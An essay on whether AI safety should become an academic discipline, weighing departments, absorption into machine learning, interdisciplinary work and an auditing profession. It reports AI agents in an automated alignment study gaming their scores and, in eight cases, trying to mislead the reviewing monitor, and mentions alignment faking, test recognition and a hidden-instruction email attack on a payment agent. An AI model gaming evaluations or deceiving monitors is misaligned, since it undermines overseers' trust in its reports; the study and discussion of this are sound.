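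Regulators created steady work in genetic toxicology but few university departments, and the same could easily happen in AI safety. A developer that needs an audit can hire a consultancy, which can recruit computer scientists and accountants and train them itself. Anthropic's agreement with Accenture suggests that consultancies are already prepared to do this. Routine audits could also become a service role, as routine mutation tests did.

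In financial auditing, by contrast, accountants formed professional bodies that examine newcomers, and universities teach courses that prepare students for the exams. An AI audit law would do more to build a discipline if it required auditors to have a recognised qualification, because people would then have to agree on what the qualification covers. That would be difficult now. Infobae reports that Anthropic has proposed that outside evaluators should be able to notice when a test fails, for example because the model is only pretending to be aligned. Researchers do not yet have a reliable way to do this, so an examiner could hardly grade a candidate on it.

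Legal demand for audits also affects who counts as independent. If a developer picks and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to please the developer, a familiar problem in finance. Public funding or a regulator that assigns auditors would reduce this problem, but would also give the government more influence over a field that companies and foundations have mostly financed.

### Whether trained specialists will stay scarce

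Plans to expand AI safety usually assume that the field needs more trained people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do some of the work instead. They did the research at Anthropic, where Chen was a fellow. Their paper followed Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), which examined whether language models can help people supervise systems more capable than themselves.

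Chen and colleagues chose ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure at the same time. An agent's work went as follows:

1. It read a survey of earlier research and the results that the other agents had posted.
2. It proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result.
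3. A separate copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data.
4. The agent trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the model, and the agent started again, for up to 48 hours in total.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

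closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 closes 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 of the gap to 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is the *n*th root of their product for *n* benchmarks. If a method closes 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.47 but the geometric mean is 0.33. The geometric mean would be zero if the method did nothing on one of them, so an agent could not succeed by exploiting one easy benchmark.

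For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and earned $150 an hour. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the humans closed 20%. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents cost at most $960 over 48 hours, excluding the chips for training. An eight-hour human idea cost $1,200.

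The contest favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could see their scores and try again, while the humans had to submit an idea without testing it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by normally distributed noise, the best score would average about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value. With four methods, about the number of human ideas for each failure, the best score would average only 1.0 standard deviation above it.

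But noise cannot explain all of the agents' results. The leading method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents found useful methods, even if the comparison exaggerates their advantage over people.

Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference to their performance, but they still had human guidance because every run began with a survey of published research. When Chen and colleagues removed this survey in a trial on sycophancy, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%. That was a single run for each condition, so the size of the effect is uncertain. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on the same approach from the existing literature.

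The agents also needed supervision. Another Claude model flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about what it was doing. None of the flagged cheating produced a method that the researchers reported. The true number of cases may be higher, because the researchers could count only what the monitor caught.

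In a more ambitious trial, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The agent raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. However, the agent chose its method using Petri, the same auditing tool the researchers used to measure the result. The trial also covered only the ten failures, so it does not show that an agent could replace most of Anthropic's alignment work.

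The most important limit is that somebody had already identified all ten failures and built tests for them. Chen and colleagues say their results may not carry over to research where a person cannot easily tell whether an answer is right. Agents may therefore reduce demand for people to tune training methods against a known benchmark, which is also work a newcomer can finish in a short fellowship. They do less to replace people who notice new failures, design tests for them and judge whether a good score means anything. Anthropic added its hacking exercise with no permitted solution only after Claude had entered real organisations' systems.

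## Whether AI safety should try to become a discipline

AI safety researchers could build departments of their own, become a branch of machine learning, keep working together from their home disciplines, or train as a profession of auditors and engineers. Each of these futures has a rough parallel in one of the historical cases:

| Future | Who would judge a researcher's work | Nearest parallel | Main risk |
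|---|---|---|---|
| Separate discipline | AI safety departments | STS | Little influence on the people who build AI |
| Branch of machine learning | Machine learning researchers | Cognitive science | Absorption |
| Lasting trading zone | Each person's home discipline | Nanotechnology | Nobody is responsible for the whole |
| Profession | Examiners, clients and regulators | Bioinformatics | A service role |

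The four can coexist, and the field already has pieces of each. But they compete for the same money and students, and different people would qualify as members under each. Researchers were arguing about who belongs in AI safety before anyone proposed a department.

### What counts as AI safety

In *AI safety on whose terms?* (July 2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, objected to how companies and governments were setting priorities. They pointed out that companies were investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. They called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and asked for a sociotechnical approach, which looks at an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. For example, a program that screens benefit claims might pass every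 technical test and still do harm if the agency gives its staff no time to check the refusals.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) make a similar complaint in *What Is AI Safety?* and propose that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This includes research on biased hiring software as well as on an AI that escapes its developers' control. They reject two narrower definitions that they find in use, one that limits the field to catastrophes from future systems and one that makes it a branch of safety engineering.

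Their best argument is that most technical work does not depend on how large the harm is. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because it learned from text that contained both. Under the catastrophic definition, researchers who study how to prevent this must also claim that their results will hold for future systems. Two papers could then report the same experiments, and only the one with this claim would count as safety research.

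Harding and Kirk-Giannini are less convincing when they argue that a broad field would also prevent more harm. They compare a community that chooses projects purely by how much harm each is likely to prevent with communities that do the same within a limited range of projects. The first will do at least as well if it can make those estimates. But nobody can confidently compare a study of hiring software with a study of escaping agents, so a broad field may choose by habit or by what funders like. Some people fear that work on catastrophes would lose out in such a field. More than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Harding and Kirk-Giannini replied that this work would still get priority if it deserved it, though they suspected it would not.

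People in a broader field would also find it harder to agree on a core curriculum. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini use "discipline" for any recognisable research community and do not ask for departments. They want people who work on social harms and people who work on catastrophic harms to publish in the same places, and they want companies to stop separating their ethics teams from their safety teams. Both changes could happen in any of the four futures.

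### The general case for disciplines

Jerry Jacobs, a sociologist at the University of Pennsylvania, defended the traditional university department in his 2013 book *In Defense of Disciplines*. In *Disciplines and Interdisciplinarity in Research Universities*, a talk about the book, Jacobs (2013) defines a discipline by much the same loop of degrees and hiring that Abbott described. By this definition, Spanish is a discipline in the United States but Arabic is not, although Jacobs thinks both are equally worth studying. Demography has journals, textbooks and learned societies, but demographers mostly look for jobs in sociology departments.

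The loop protects people from open competition, so they can spend years on a difficult skill or a risky idea. Interdisciplinary programmes rarely offer this much time. Jacobs says a dean typically plans five years ahead. He cites research by Roger Geiger and Creso Sa, which found that Duke University did not renew most of its interdisciplinary initiatives after five years. Few doctoral students could apply, enrol and graduate in that time.

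Jacobs also thinks interdisciplinary fields tend to be narrower than disciplines. If 20 disciplines have 20 specialties each, there are 400 specialties and 400 × 399 / 2 = 79,800 ways to pair them. No university could build a programme for more than a tiny share of these. He finds that ideas travel quickly between departments anyway, and he regards interdisciplinarity as a transitional form. Successful fields acquire societies and journals, and if they also get departments, those departments increasingly hire only people with degrees in the field.

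If he is right, AI safety should either form its own departments or rely on existing ones. He also warns that the more departments a programme spans, the more its decisions pass from professors to deans and presidents. This seems relevant to AI safety, where foundation officers and company executives already make many of those decisions.

Jacobs's historical evidence is weaker than his account of how the loop works. American disciplines flourished after the Second World War, but research funding also grew, so it is hard to say how much of the progress was due to the departments. In *New book — In Defense of Disciplines* (2014), he also concedes that teaching organised around a theme works better in applied fields than in the liberal arts, and AI safety is at least partly an applied field.

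### A separate discipline

The case for independence is strongest for research that no host discipline rewards. *An Alignment Journal* argues that workshops do not give researchers the formal publications they need to advance their careers. It says online forums respond faster, but experts examine only the most popular work closely, and universities give them no credit for doing so. The Alignment Journal's remedy is to pay reviewers and credit them by name. Degrees are also starting to appear. The University of Florida is developing a two-year master's in AI safety that combines technical training with ethics and policy, which it describes as the first interdisciplinary programme of its kind.

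A department could also hire people whom both computer scientists and philosophers would turn down, as Cornell did with Trevor Pinch when its sociologists declined a joint appointment. Its professors could publish without a company's permission. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed the company's papers and commented mostly on how the work would look. He said researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be able to publish.

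The people who build AI might take as little notice of an AI safety department as most scientists took of STS. AI safety has already spent years somewhat apart from academic machine learning. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes its members as an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and traces how online forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions held it together. The paper opens with an imagined student who reads about AI risk in a campus group, joins the forums and then takes a job building language models. This student has learned a creole, since nobody required them to study philosophy or computer security first.

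A group with its own language can overlook what its neighbours know. The magazine Transformer reports that researchers in natural language processing were frustrated with newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's internal computations step by step. They said the newcomers kept reinventing existing methods because they didn't engage with mainstream academic conferences. Other critics compared research on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims, with the ape language studies of fifty years ago, whose enthusiasts read too much into what the animals did. Transformer had little to gain from these criticisms, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for much of the field.

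The community has become more open since Ahmed and colleagues studied it. They emphasised its philanthropic funding, especially from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company collapsed in 2022. Governments now fund some of the research, and UK AISI has announced the first 60 grants of its Alignment Project, whose total funding has reached £27 million. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) reported that the field had no independent conference. It now has at least one, and most safety papers at the main machine learning conferences come from people outside the specialised organisations. These people could make a new discipline less insular, but many already have a host discipline that rewards them and may not want to join.

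### A branch of machine learning

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) made an early case for treating safety as ordinary machine learning. It contrasted its experimental approach to modern systems with the more philosophical work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studied much more advanced AI. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) later set out a similar research agenda. If safety is part of machine learning, everyone who trains a model can learn it in the usual courses and read about it in the usual conference papers.

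Machine learning researchers seem to have become more receptive to safety. In the survey reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 68% wanted their field to give safety a higher priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016, although the definitions of safety may have differed. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) argues that a focus on extinction could drive away people who want safer systems but doubt such predictions. It draws on a systematic review that found a large body of work on practical problems with current AI. The review covered 383 peer-reviewed papers published up to November 2023, according to *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, a Tech Policy Press article by one of the reviewers. This is good evidence that safety research is broader than its reputation suggests. But a review of peer-reviewed papers will miss much of the work on catastrophic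 risk, because many people who do that work publish on forums.

Cognitive science shows how a large host discipline can impose its own standards on a field. Psychologists who reviewed cognitive science papers came to expect an experiment in every one, and machine learning reviewers could similarly expect every safety paper to improve a benchmark score. Researchers who study rare failures, or how a company should respond to them, would then have to publish elsewhere.

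Absorption can still be worthwhile if the absorbing discipline changes. Jacobs cites behavioural economics, which owes much to two psychologists, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Economists took up their ideas, and Kahneman received the economics Nobel in 2002. Yet in 2013 the American Economic Association listed behavioural economics only among its 891 narrowest specialties, so ideas can influence a discipline without gaining much of a place in its official classification.

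Economists could adopt these ideas without giving up much, whereas some safety research would delay a product or make it less useful. Machine learning is therefore likely to absorb the parts of AI safety that also improve models, such as training them to follow instructions reliably. Its researchers have less reason to take up work that might mainly lead a company not to release something.

### Working from home disciplines

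Researchers could also leave the arrangement roughly as it is. A lawyer at a law school can study AI liability without worrying whether AI safety will still have funders in ten years. A security specialist who stays among security specialists will hear about new attacks sooner. Jacobs thinks universities already combine departments with flexible research centres. The 25 leading American research universities had more than 100 such centres each on average. Lazar and Nelson's sociotechnical approach also suits this arrangement, because it needs more kinds of expertise than any single department has.

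The weakness is that each discipline rewards its own part of the work. Hendrycks and colleagues compare safety methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where a hazard gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. Suppose that safety training, monitoring and containment each fail to stop one dangerous action in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together on one action in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If the same trick defeats all three, they fail together on one in ten.

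A machine learning researcher can measure the first slice and a security specialist can measure the third, but neither can tell from one slice whether the real figure is closer to one in a thousand or one in ten. Someone has to test the whole system, but that work may not earn them promotion in either department. Research on whether nanoparticles are toxic has the same problem.

Fields named after a danger may be especially likely to fragment. Pennsylvania State University had 21 research centres for homeland security, on subjects from terrorism to keeping chemical weapons out of buildings, and Jacobs doubted that anyone could bring them together. A government institute could take responsibility for all of AI safety without a new discipline, but only while the government funds it.

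### A profession of auditors and engineers

Auditors and engineers could have steadier demand for their work than researchers, especially where the law requires audits. Some researchers also think safety engineering offers common ground. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote a 2023 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, who hoped safety engineering methods would bring together people who study social harms and people who study extreme risks.

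A safety engineer identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how serious it is, and tries to reduce the risk. Suppose an AI agent reads a company's email and pays its invoices. An incoming message might contain hidden instructions to pay a criminal. The engineer could send the agent a thousand such messages and count how often it pays. If it pays too often, the company might require a person to approve any payment to a new account.

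Some universities already teach a simple version of this. Higher Ed Dive reports that AI ethicists often carry out audits, and that some ethics programmes have students design an AI tool and then audit it. The auditors ask, for example, whether the training data is accurate and whether anyone tested the tool before release. These are sensible questions for a hospital buying software, but they would not reveal whether an advanced model was hiding what it could do.

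Bioinformatics shows how easily a field with reliable demand can end up in a service role. Developers would decide what to submit for audit and when, and auditors would check it against a list of known hazards. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that traditional safety engineering has no equivalent of an autonomous agent, so the list would be least reliable for the newest risks. AI agents might also take over the routine tests. However, a law could forbid developers to release a system until an auditor has approved it, which would give auditors a power that bioinformaticians never had over biologists.

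### Whether there is time

In the four historical cases, the first doctoral programmes took roughly 20 to 30 years to appear. At that pace, AI safety's first programmes would appear between 2020 and 2030 if we count from the founding of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000, or between 2036 and 2046 if we count from the publication of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016.

Forecasts for advanced AI span an even wider range. In October 2025 OpenAI set itself the goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it still had that target in September 2026. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts about a broader milestone, AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Their median date was 2050, assuming that it arrives before 2100.

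A new department would come too late if the forecasts of short timelines are right. *AI Degrees on the Rise* describes curricula as slow to change because a professor has to learn the subject and propose a course, which a committee then has to approve. Even if a university approved a department in 2027 and admitted its first doctoral students in 2029, they would graduate around 2034. Field-building could still help people who are already trained. A funder could pay experienced security specialists to spend a year on AI agents, or help companies and evaluators agree on what an incident report should contain.

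People who expect advanced AI soon tend to be impatient with journals. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that somebody who expects it within two years might see no time to stand around writing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said that even the fastest conferences take about three months. But a short deadline also makes mistakes harder to correct, because if companies adopt a safety method that does not work, there may be no later study to catch the error. Paid reviewers who respond within weeks would therefore be useful even on the shortest forecasts.

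The longer forecast leaves time for almost every step in building a discipline. Students who graduate in 2034 could be supervising their own doctoral students by the early 2040s. If the field spent those years on ten-week fellowships instead, it would have few people able to examine its many enthusiastic newcomers.

We can act without being sure which forecast is right. If a department is useful only on the long forecast, and we give the short one a 40% chance, the department has 60% of the expected value it would have if the long forecast were certain. That is a reason to spend less on departments, but not to give up on them. The case for urgent work is stronger than those percentages imply if AI safety has few researchers now and will have many more later, because an extra researcher probably matters most when there are few.

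The *Computer Says Maybe* podcast episode *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* questions the urgency itself, presenting AI safety as a community "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency". Ahmed has a point, because people who always expect the decisive moment within a few years will never build anything that takes ten. But a belief that a community has talked itself into can still be true. The break-ins of 2026 are better evidence of danger than anything on a forum, although they are weak evidence of when much more capable systems will arrive.

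### Where the parallels break down

None of the four historical fields faced a few companies that controlled the best instruments and could hire away the people who used them. STS researchers needed scientists' cooperation to watch them at work, but they could also study published papers and archives. Even if an AI safety department could hire whomever it liked, it might still have no access to an unreleased model. It would also struggle to keep its staff. According to Transformer, the average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median pay of OpenAI's technical staff.

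The comparison with cognitive science fails because psychologists had no product to sell when they reviewed a paper on memory, whereas many leading machine learning researchers work for companies whose models a safety paper might criticise. Absorption by machine learning would therefore partly mean absorption by those companies. This could give safety researchers more influence over how companies build models, but make it harder for them to publish unfavourable findings.

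Nanotechnologists could return to their home disciplines because they could buy a microscope or book time in a public clean room. The training records of the strongest AI models are not for sale to a law school or philosophy department, and open-weight models are only a partial substitute.

AI auditors may depend on one company for both their access and their fee, whereas biologists did not pay bioinformaticians to certify that an experiment was safe. Genetic toxicology is a closer parallel, because chemical companies had products to defend and regulators wanted tests. Even so, a university laboratory could buy a pesticide and run the Ames test on it. Outsiders can similarly query a closed model, but they can't see how its developer trained it or what it does inside the company.

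An AI model also differs from a microscope or a database because it is both an instrument and the object of the research, and it can now do some of the research itself. Evaluators have to consider whether a model can recognise a test, a problem that Ames did not have with the bacteria in his test. These differences may give machine learning researchers, security specialists and philosophers a more lasting reason to work together than microscopes gave physicists and biologists. They also mean that a company that withdraws a model can take away the instrument, the object of study and some of the labour at once.
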